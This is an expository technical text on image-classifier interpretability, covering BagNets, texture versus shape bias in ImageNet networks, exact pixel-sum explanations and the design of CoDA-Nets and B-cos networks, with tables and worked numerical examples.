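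In their last comparison, Brendel and Bethge tested whether the image regions that matter for a BagNet's decisions also matter for those of other networks. They masked 8-by-8 patches of an image, starting with those that scored highest on a BagNet heatmap, then gave the masked image to an ordinary network and recorded how far the probability of its leading class fell. For comparison, they also chose patches at random and with four post-hoc methods applied to the ordinary network itself. Of these, saliency and Integrated Gradients use the gradient, while ε-LRP and DeepLIFT pass the score backwards through the layers by special rules.

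The table gives the average probability of the leading class after masking 100 patches, about an eighth of the image. Lower values mean that the heatmap better identified the parts of the image the network's prediction depended on.

| Source of the heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
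| ε-LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

A BagNet has no access to the network being tested, yet it usually located the image regions that network was sensitive to better than methods that could inspect every weight. The one exception was VGG-16, where DeepLIFT beat BagNet-33.

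This result is striking, but it may be partly due to weaknesses in the post-hoc methods. Their maps are often noisy, so some masks may cover unimportant pixels. A map that simply marked the object might also do well, whatever strategy the network used, but Brendel and Bethge didn't include one for comparison.

The order of the BagNets also suggests that the quality of the heatmaps depends on more than how similarly the networks decide. BagNet-33 has the logits closest to VGG-16's, yet BagNet-17 gives the best heatmap for all four networks. One likely reason is that a 17-pixel patch locates the evidence more precisely than a 33-pixel one. The test shows that BagNets and ordinary networks need many of the same regions, but it can't show that they use them in the same way, because a network that checks whether an eye lies above a nose would also do worse when the eye disappears.

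Brendel and Bethge interpret the higher probabilities for the networks other than VGG-16 as a sign that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account. That is possible, but a network's probability could also stay higher under small masks because the network has more redundant local evidence, or because it was more confident before masking.

### BagNets as stand-ins for other models

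If BagNets and ordinary networks share many cues, a BagNet can help find the weaknesses of a model that nobody can inspect. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) tried this with driving scenes in *Patch Shortcuts*. They trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether an image contained a car, and looked only at its outputs. They then trained a BagNet-17 on the same task and images to stand in for it. The ResNet-50 reached 97.5% accuracy and the BagNet-17 reached 97.0%.

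Rosenzweig and colleagues then looked for patches that had a "car" logit in the top 1% but contained no part of a car, according to a pixel-by-pixel labelling of the scene. These included trash cans, curbs and parts of buildings. They copied each patch to 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and checked whether the ResNet-50's classification changed from "no car" to "car".

On average, a patch chosen by the BagNet succeeded at 20.6 of the 198 positions, compared with 11.9 for a random patch without a car. Pasting in any patch creates artificial edges, so Rosenzweig and colleagues also tested the chosen patches with their pixels shuffled, which succeeded at 5.3 positions, and with every pixel set to the average colour, which succeeded at 8.0. The content of the patches clearly mattered, and some of the BagNet's false cues carried over to the ResNet, but the chosen patches succeeded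 less than twice as often as random ones.

A patch's effect on the ResNet-50 also depended on its position. Patches in the lower part of the image, where cars usually appear, often changed the network's prediction, especially on the side of the oncoming lane. Patches above street level had almost no effect. A BagNet cannot use local cues this way because it ignores position.

In this use, the BagNet only proposes suspicious patches, and the black box's responses confirm or reject each one, so the two models don't have to decide alike. Using a BagNet's heatmap to explain another network's decision would be much riskier. The BagNet would also miss any shortcut that depends on position or on an area wider than 17 pixels.

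### VGG-16 and the deeper networks

The evidence that standard networks decide the way BagNets do is strongest for VGG-16. VGG-16 still classifies images well when their layout is scrambled, shows few interactions between distant parts of an image, and is highly sensitive to masking the regions BagNets use as evidence. Each result has other possible explanations, but no single one explains all three.

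ResNets and DenseNets rely on many of the same image regions as BagNets, but they combine the evidence less additively. Their large receptive fields may be part of the reason. *This actually looks like that* (2024), which builds a medical classifier on a BagNet, gives ResNet-50's receptive field as 427 by 427 pixels, nearly twice the width of the usual input. More layers also allow more complicated combinations of features.

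However, a network that can combine distant information doesn't necessarily depend on doing so. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that accuracy changed relatively little when vision transformers could exchange information only between nearby patches. This restriction doesn't turn a transformer into a BagNet, because information can still travel across the image over several layers. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* argues from heatmaps that conventionally trained networks also learn to label individual patches. This would give them the local evidence a BagNet uses, though they may also use it in other ways.

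Brendel and Bethge state their conclusion more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion. They write in the discussion that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part", and the experiments support that for the networks they tested. In the abstract, they suggest that the gains since the visual-word era came mostly from fine-tuning. That is defensible for VGG-16 but goes further than the evidence for ResNets and DenseNets. The extra accuracy of those networks came with stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, and none of the five comparisons shows what those interactions contribute.

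## Texture, local shape and the arrangement of parts

People often sum up the BagNet results by saying that ImageNet networks ignore global structure, or that they recognise textures and not shapes. These are different claims. Colour aside, a picture of an object contains at least four kinds of information that such summaries run together:

- Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. One bottle isn't a texture, but a picture packed with bottles can be.
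- Local shape means the edges and contours within a small patch, such as the curve of a beak.
- The outline, or silhouette, is the boundary between the object and its background.
- Configural shape is the arrangement of the object's parts, such as a saddle above a frame with a wheel at each end.

BagNet-33 can use local shape as well as texture, because a 33-pixel patch can contain a beak or a few typewriter keys. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that texture alone is enough for ImageNet. When an object fills much of the frame, the network can't use its outline or the arrangement of its parts, because these extend beyond a single patch.

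Outline and configural shape overlap, since the outline of a dog shows that its legs are below its body. But an outline leaves out everything inside it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, whose outlines are both rectangles.

Suppose someone cuts up a photograph of a bicycle and rearranges the parts, with both wheels above the saddle and the pedals on the handlebars. A model that used only one kind of information should respond as follows.

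| Information used | Effect of moving the parts | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Tyre tread and chain links stay the same | Bicycle |
| Local shape | Curves of the rims and edges of the pedals stay the same | Bicycle |
| Outline | Changes completely | Probably another class |
| Configural shape | Changes completely | Not a bicycle |

A model that uses all four is harder to predict. A person would see that the bicycle was in pieces, but would still pick "bicycle" from a fixed list because nothing else on the list comes closer. A network that gives the same answer may be insensitive to the arrangement, or it may detect the arrangement but have no better label. This ambiguity affects every test that scrambles an object and checks whether the label stays the same.

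### Cats with elephant skin

The claim about texture comes mainly from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), whose coauthors include Brendel and Bethge. A CNN is a convolutional neural network. The experiment used images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. For example, ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

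Geirhos and colleagues made the images with style transfer, which is related to the texture synthesis described above. Style transfer produces an image that keeps the layout of one picture and matches the Gram matrices of another. They combined 160 objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures from 16 everyday categories, using only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, and produced 1,280 conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

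If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

VGG-16, which behaved most like a BagNet in the 2019 comparisons, also favoured texture most strongly.

To test whether the architecture caused the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting data set, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so the original preference came from the training data.

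Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the stylised pictures. ResNet-50 reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.0% on this data set, BagNet-33 reached 48.9% and BagNet-9 reached 10.0%. They take the low BagNet scores as a sign that the new task requires long-range information. With 1,000 classes and uninformative textures, 48.9% is still a lot to get from small patches, and most of it probably comes from local shape.

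### Problems with the conflict images

Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so it excludes answers that match neither. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they allowed answers from all 1,000 classes, the answers of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the rest.

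Texture also covers more of the image than shape does, because style transfer spreads it over the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the effect of this by making the background white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of background restored.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The texture pictures contain contours, so an answer that counts as "texture" may be based on local shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

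Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate shape and texture images, and scored networks by how highly the correct class ranked among all 1,000. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The researchers chose classes that people and networks can recognise from one cue alone, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. ResNet-50 can therefore use both cues about equally well when each is clear, but the score doesn't measure how much it relies on each in ordinary photographs.

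### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs rather than images with conflicting cues. They weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. To weaken shape, they cut each image into square tiles and shuffled them. They describe a 3-by-3 grid as suppressing global shape and a 6-by-6 grid as suppressing local shape.

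The test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and twenty people took part. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned by matching images with their captions.

| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
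| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the second point well, since they share the same architecture.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the manipulations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that their smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while their 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture also mattered more when they used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The basic ResNet-50 then kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with smoothed textures and 24% with shuffled tiles. Telling one retriever from another takes more surface detail than telling a cat from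 a truck, and the Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes that depended most on texture. Still, shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes.

These findings are compatible with the BagNet results. On a 224-pixel image, the tiles of a 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than a BagNet-33 patch. Seams between tiles would cut through all but 16 of BagNet-33's 576 patches, so it might well lose much of its accuracy in this test too, although it never uses long-range information. The drop to 28% is therefore what we would expect of a network that relies on contours a few dozen pixels across.

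The 3-by-3 shuffle is more informative about arrangement, because its 75-pixel tiles can hold a whole ear or wheel. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, so it rarely needed the parts to be in the right places. This doesn't show that it can't use their arrangement, because people can, and they kept 97% of their accuracy. Shuffling measures only whether an observer needs the arrangement to name the object.

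### One set of pieces, two animals

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that requires using the arrangement of parts. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, Doshi and colleagues ran the model twice, once on the picture in its first arrangement with one animal as the description, and once on the rearranged picture with the other animal. They then combined the model's two corrections. After enough steps, the same pieces formed one animal in the first arrangement and the other animal in the second.

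The configural shape score is the share of the 72 picture pairs for which a model correctly names the animal in both pictures. With nine possible animals, random guessing would give 1/81, or 1.2%. A model that depended only on which pieces were present would give both pictures the same label and score zero. Suppressing texture doesn't help a model tell the two pictures apart, since they share their textures.

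The table lists some of the 86 networks tested. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, while SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is the figure given earlier.

| Model | Learned from | ImageNet top-1 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labels | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | Labels | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
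| ResNet-50 | Labels | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

EVA-CLIP, another model aligned with language, also reached 77.8%. The best scores were close to those of human volunteers. The BagNets solved between one and four pairs. ResNet-50 solved 12 and ViT-B/16 solved 17, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

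The BagNets also control for the new edges created where the rearranged pieces meet, since a network could in principle identify the animal from those edges alone. The BagNets process these edges too and still fail, so cues up to 33 pixels wide aren't enough. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, and a network with larger local features might do better without representing the whole animal. Some of ResNet-50's 12 pairs could come from such features.

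Scores may also be low because the pictures look like paintings. A network trained on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf even if it handles arrangement well. SigLIP's captioned training images probably included many paintings.

A second analysis makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of different pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces remained more alike than two wolves made from different pieces, up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, the two wolves became the more alike pair just beyond the middle layers, and by the end it made no difference whether two pictures shared pieces.

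The test also separates configural shape from shape bias. Training on stylised images, or on images with small adversarial changes designed to mislead the network, raised shape bias a great deal but barely changed the configural score. A network can learn to disregard misleading texture and rely on local contours. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had already questioned whether the two abilities were the same. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in configural scores.

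### Cutting off distant patches

In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one part of the network at a time, so that each patch could receive information either only from patches at most one or two steps away or only from patches farther away.

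DINOv2's configural score collapsed when only nearby patches were available, most severely when this restriction applied to the middle layers. The score hardly changed when only distant patches were available. The supervised ViT-B/16, which already had a low score, depended less on distant patches.

The experiment shows that local exchange in the middle layers isn't enough for DINOv2 to solve the anagrams. It is weaker evidence that distance itself matters, because the two restrictions remove very different amounts of information. A patch in the middle of the grid has at most 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, and more than 240 farther away. Limiting each patch to 13 distant patches would make the comparison fairer.

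### Other tests of outline and layout

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity to layout by showing each network a photograph and two scrambled versions of it, made with the Gram-matrix method. They checked whether the network's features for the photograph differed most from those for the other two images. Networks trained on labels mostly did worse than people. CLIP and networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of images did much better, sometimes better than people. Further training on classification substantially reduced sensitivity to layout.

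The task is easier than the anagrams in one respect, because a network might pick out the photograph for being the only natural image of the three. But the two tasks gave similar results on the role of training. Among networks trained on labels, the transformers were not consistently better than the convolutional ones.

In 2018, convolutional networks were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 newer models, including chatbots that accept images, on 80 silhouettes, and 34 of the models were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 matched the error consistency that people show with one another. The models that don't answer in text had an advantage over the 2018 networks, because Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple classifier for them on separate examples. A silhouette also contains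 local shape, such as a pointed ear or the tip of a wing, so naming it doesn't require the whole outline.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for outline information inside 25 transformers. A linear classifier learned to tell from a patch's features whether the patch belonged to an object or the background, and was then tested on images in which random textures or colours filled both regions. For many of the networks it was almost as accurate as before, so their features must reflect the shapes of the regions. Accuracy tended to fall more for networks trained to recognise objects, with the clear exception of DeiT III. Separating an object from its background is only a first step towards recognising how its parts are arranged, and a network may contain this information without using it to choose a label.

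### Which networks still fit the 2019 account

The central claim of 2019 holds up reasonably well for VGG-16 and for ResNet-50 with basic training. Both networks rely heavily on local evidence, and ResNet-50 shows little ability to use the arrangement of parts. Much of that evidence is local shape, so "texture" is too narrow a name for it.

Modern training makes ResNet-50 much less sensitive to shuffled tiles, but this isn't evidence that it uses configural shape. A network that still classifies shuffled images well may just be better at using small fragments. The supervised ViT-B/16 is about as robust to shuffling as the retrained ResNet-50, yet it solves fewer than a quarter of the anagrams.

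The 2019 account does not describe what DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP can do, because no model that only adds up evidence from small patches could match their anagram scores. It is less clear how much they use the arrangement of parts in ordinary photographs. CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, the same as people, so it can often classify images without the arrangement.

A high ImageNet score is very weak evidence that a model uses configural shape. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are less than two points apart on ImageNet but 54 points apart on the anagrams. Kim and colleagues found that, among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were more sensitive to both shape and texture, but the shape images in that study include local contours as well as the overall form.

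## Writing a network's output as an exact sum over pixels

A BagNet can divide its logits among patches only because each feature depends on a single patch. If a network's features depend on the whole image, one alternative is to write each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that can change from image to image.

Let x be a vector that lists all the pixel values of an image. A model is dynamic linear if its logits equal

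W(x) x

where the matrix W(x) has one row per class and depends only on the image and the model's trained parameters. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, state this as a formal definition and apply it to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. For class c, pixel value j contributes W_cj(x) × x_j. Adding up the three colour contributions at each position gives one number per pixel, and these numbers form the heatmap.

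The contributions add up exactly to the logit, so the explanation has completeness, as a BagNet's patch contributions do. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines completeness relative to a baseline image, requiring the contributions to add up to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's. The two definitions agree for an all-zero baseline, because W(x)x is zero when every pixel is zero. The paper calls completeness a sanity check.

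### A network with two units

Consider an "image" with just two pixel values, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and a network with two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2) = 3

The logit for class A is 2h₁ − h₂ = 1, and the logit for class B is h₂ = 3, so the network predicts B. Both units are active, meaning that their sums are positive, so we can substitute the sums into the logits:

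A = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 4

B = x₁ − x₂ + 2

| Class | From x₁ | From x₂ | Pixels together | Biases | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The output of any ReLU network has the form W(x)x + b(x). The matrix W(x) is the gradient of the logits, because a small enough change to the pixels leaves the same units active, so W(x) and b(x) stay the same. Input×Gradient therefore shows only the W(x)x part. In the example, the pixel contributions favour A by 5 to 1, but the biases reverse the result.

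The weights and the bias term both depend on the image. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, the second unit's sum is −1 and its output is zero. The logit for A is then 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 = 4, so its weights and bias term have both changed. b(x) is therefore not a fixed offset that can be subtracted from every image's logit.

### How much the biases matter

Biases enter a deep network at every layer. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) derives, layer by layer, how each bias then passes through the weights of the active units above it. Normalisation layers usually add more biases, because they subtract an average from their inputs and add a learned constant.

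Böhle and colleagues measured the effect in small B-cos ResNets that they trained with biases on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they calculated how much of the gap between the two highest logits came from b(x). The answer depended on the kind of normalisation:

- With BatchNorm or InstanceNorm, which normalise each feature map separately, the biases accounted for most of the gap.
- With LayerNorm, which normalises all of an image's feature maps together, the biases did not seem decisive.
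- With PositionNorm, which normalises across the feature maps at each position, the biases even seemed to favour the runner-up.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that a network using only its bias term still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing. The bias term can carry this much information because it depends on which units the image activates.

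One remedy is to include the biases in the explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, multiply each bias by the gradient of the logit with respect to it. In the example above, the bias of −1 in the first unit contributes −1 × 2 = −2 to class A, and the bias of 2 in the second contributes 2 × −1 = −2, which together make up the missing −4. Since a convolutional layer applies its biases at every position, these contributions also form maps, which can be enlarged and added to the pixel map.

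The picture made from the full sum usually loses the sum's exactness. According to the 2024 review, the practical version takes absolute values, rescales the maps and drops the biases of the fully connected layer. It also isn't obvious that a bias should be assigned to the pixels underneath it, since the network adds the same constant whatever those pixels contain.

### Networks without biases

The other remedy is to remove the biases from the network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show what this achieves for ReLU networks. Without biases, multiplying an image by a positive number α multiplies every logit by α:

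f(αx) = α f(x)

Fading an image to black therefore leaves the same units active, so the gradient stays constant. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along this path, so it gives the same result as Input×Gradient. It then needs one gradient calculation instead of the usual 20 to 300, and the contributions add up to the logit.

Hesse and colleagues found the loss of accuracy surprisingly minor in the two applications they tested. In ImageNet results from Böhle and colleagues, the loss seems to vary more between networks. Without biases in the convolution and normalisation layers, top-1 accuracy was 0.8 points lower for VGG-11, 2.6 points lower for ResNet-50 and 7.3 points lower for ResNet-101. ResNet-152 is deeper still but lost only 4.9 points, so part of the loss may come from training runs that went badly rather than from a need for biases.

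A network without bias parameters can also learn to reproduce the effect of biases. Some of the B-cos networks that Böhle and colleagues trained used the edges of the image, which are always present, to add a large positive amount to every class logit. They used features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The resulting heatmaps were complete and correct, but they highlighted the border of the image. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues instead changed the training targets to prevent the networks from doing this.

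### An exact sum can be empty

Completeness is surprisingly easy to achieve. Take any function f that turns an image into a single number, and for any non-zero image x define

W(x) = f(x) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Then W(x)x = f(x)‖x‖² / ‖x‖² = f(x), exactly and with no bias term.

For the two-pixel image above, ‖x‖² = 2² + 1² = 5. The logit for class B is 3, so the weights are 1.2 and 0.6 and the contributions are 2.4 and 0.6. The contributions add up to the logit, but each pixel's share is proportional to its squared brightness. A cat detector and a tumour detector would therefore produce the same heatmap for the same picture, apart from its overall scale and sign, so the heatmap contains no information about how either detector works.

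Infinitely many other sets of weights give the same output, because adding weights to a row of W(x) leaves the total unchanged if the added weights, multiplied by the pixel values, sum to zero. Completeness requires only that the contributions to each class sum to that class's output, which is one equation per class for the 150,528 pixel values in a 224-by-224 colour image.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) faced this problem in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* when they designed models of the form f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network computes the coefficients θ(x). Without further constraints, they write, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. They therefore added a training penalty that keeps θ(x) close to the model's gradient, so that the coefficients predict the effect of small changes in x. *A Comprehensive Survey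 on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) likewise warns that giving a network a separate structure for contributions doesn't make them meaningful.

W(x) can tell us something about the mechanism if we build it from the operations of the layers. Suppose each layer l multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input:

a_l = W_l(a_{l−1}) a_{l−1}

Then the matrix for the whole network is the product of the layers' matrices, W(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁. In a bias-free ReLU network, W_l is the layer's weight matrix with the rows of inactive units set to zero. The network uses the numbers in these matrices to compute the logit, whereas the formula with f(x)xᵀ can be applied only once f(x) is known. Stopping the product at an earlier layer gives an exact explanation of a unit in that layer.

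### Why the weights of a ReLU network are hard to read

Even a W(x) built this way usually looks like noise for a ReLU network, partly because thousands of units switch on or off depending on the image, and W(x) reflects all of those switches. But even a single linear unit can have weights that look nothing like what it detects, as Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) show with a two-input example in *Learning how to explain neural networks*.

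Let y be the signal to detect and ε a distractor, such as the overall brightness of the scene. The inputs are

x₁ = y + ε

x₂ = ε

The unit can recover y exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second input contains no signal, yet its weight has the same magnitude as the first input's. Noise-cancelling headphones similarly use a microphone to pick up sound that they then remove.

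If y = 0.5 and ε = 3, the contributions are 3.5 and −3. The distractor cancels when they are added, leaving the correct total of 0.5. A heatmap shows each contribution separately, so it would have two strong spots of opposite sign, caused almost entirely by the distractor.

Changing only the distractor also changes the weights. If x₂ were 2ε, the correct weights would be 1 and −0.5, although the signal would be the same. A weight vector therefore describes how to extract the signal, which can be very different from what the signal looks like.

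Kindermans and colleagues found signs of the same problem in VGG-16. They estimated a direction from data for individual units, and it captured more of the relevant information than the unit's own weight vector did. Their solution is a post-hoc method that learns from data which part of each unit's input is signal.

In the ReLU heatmap, a negative weight on the background accurately describes what the unit does, but it does not much help someone who wants to know which parts of the image the network used as evidence of a bird.

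Kindermans and colleagues also point out an exception to the distractor argument. If the disturbance is unstructured random noise, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the shortest weight vector that gives the right output points in the direction of the signal. Weights can therefore resemble the signal if something in the training favours resemblance over cancelling the disturbance.

### Dynamic alignment units

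Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks, or CoDA-Nets, were the first networks from the B-cos group to build in such a preference. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, replaced the ordinary unit, which applies the same weights to every input, with a dynamic alignment unit that computes new weights for each input:

output = w(x)ᵀx, with w(x) = g(ABx + b)

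For a unit with d inputs, this works as follows:

1. The matrix B compresses the d inputs into r numbers, where r is much smaller than d.
2. The matrix A expands them into d numbers again, and the unit adds a bias vector b.
3. The function g rescales the result to a length of at most 1, which gives the weight vector w(x).
4. The unit multiplies its inputs by these weights and sums the products.

The bias b affects the output only through the weights, so the unit is dynamic linear and its contributions sum exactly to the output.

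An ordinary unit can produce a large output by having large weights. But because the length of w(x) is limited, a B-cos unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, the weights (0.6, 0.8) give an output of 5, (1, 0) give 3, and (0.8, −0.6) give 0. The network can produce a high logit only if the weights align well with their inputs in layer after layer, so training it to produce a high logit for the correct class pushes the weights to align.

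The compression step is just as important. If AB copied the input, w(x) would be x/‖x‖ for every image. The alignment would be perfect, but the explanation would be the empty one described above. A unit with a small r can align with only a few patterns, so training has to select them. Böhle and his coauthors demonstrated this by training a single unit with r = 3 to maximise its output on 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After training, the matrix AB encoded the three digits without the noise.

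A black pixel has the value zero in all three colours, so it can't contribute to a weighted sum, and a black cat would provide no evidence. CoDA-Nets therefore receive each pixel as six numbers, the three colour values and one minus each of them. The networks also divide their logits by a constant T. A larger T forces the weights to align more closely before the network can make a confident prediction, which made the heatmaps better at picking out the right image in a grid. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 93.6% for the best model, with T = 10, to 93.2% for one with T = 1,000.

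Because W(x) varies with the input, it is no longer the gradient. For example, f(x) = x² equals W(x)x with W(x) = x, but its gradient is 2x. Removing a pixel also changes the weights on all the others, so the resulting drop in the logit may not equal that pixel's contribution, which matters for deletion tests.

### What CoDA-Nets achieved and why they were hard to scale

On small images, CoDA-Nets were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The table compares them with ResNets on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

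| Data set | CoDA-Net | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6–93.8% | 93.6% (ResNet-56) |
| TinyImageNet | 54.4% | 52.0% (ResNet-34) |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.5% | 79.2% (ResNet-50) |

The first two ResNet figures come from other publications, so the comparison is rough. The third is for the best of four ResNet-50s that Böhle and his coauthors trained with the same procedure as the CoDA-Net. They also list 78.5% on CIFAR-10 for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks.

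Networks built from dynamic alignment units had no result for the full ImageNet because training took too long. An ordinary unit that looks at a 3-by-3 window of 256 feature maps has 2,304 weights. A dynamic alignment unit with the same inputs would need a matrix of 5.3 million entries to compute its weights. Compressing the matrix to rank r = 32 reduces this to about 147,000 entries. The unit must also compute a new weight vector at every position in the image.

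In *Optimising for Interpretability*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) divided by an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, which takes less computation than the length itself. For one large network, this cut memory use from 30.0 to 9.7 gigabytes and the time for about 8,000 training steps from 14.1 to 8.7 minutes.

The CoDA models for the full ImageNet were still hybrids, in which CoDA layers replaced only the last layers of a trained ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 76.1% for the original network to 74.7% with the fewest CoDA layers and 71.4% with the most. In these hybrids, the readable part of the explanation goes back only to the features that the remaining ResNet layers produce, and those features can depend on large areas of the image.

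The hybrids also test whether alignment matters. Heatmaps located the right image in a grid well when they covered only CoDA layers, but did worse once they included a block of ResNet layers. Böhle and his coauthors conclude that dynamic linearity alone isn't enough. But the ResNet layers also contain biases that the heatmaps leave out, so missing alignment may not explain the whole drop.

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) still encouraged weights to align with the input, but went back to giving each unit a single fixed weight vector. They scaled the unit's output by how well that vector matches the input. These units can replace ordinary ones in existing architectures.

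## The B-cos unit and why its weights come to resemble the input

Leaving the bias aside, an ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x. That number depends on three things:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This cosine is the alignment between the weights and the input.

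In 2022 Böhle and colleagues made two changes. So that training can't raise the output just by lengthening the weights, they fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, writing ŵ for w/‖w‖. They also raised the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign. The size of the output is then ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B. Since ŵ · x already contains one factor of the cosine, the unit can also be written as

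output = ŵ · x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The B-cos unit multiplies a dot product by a factor between 0 and 1. The designer chooses the parameter B, which is at least 1, before training. Image classifiers usually use B = 2, while *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 for language models.

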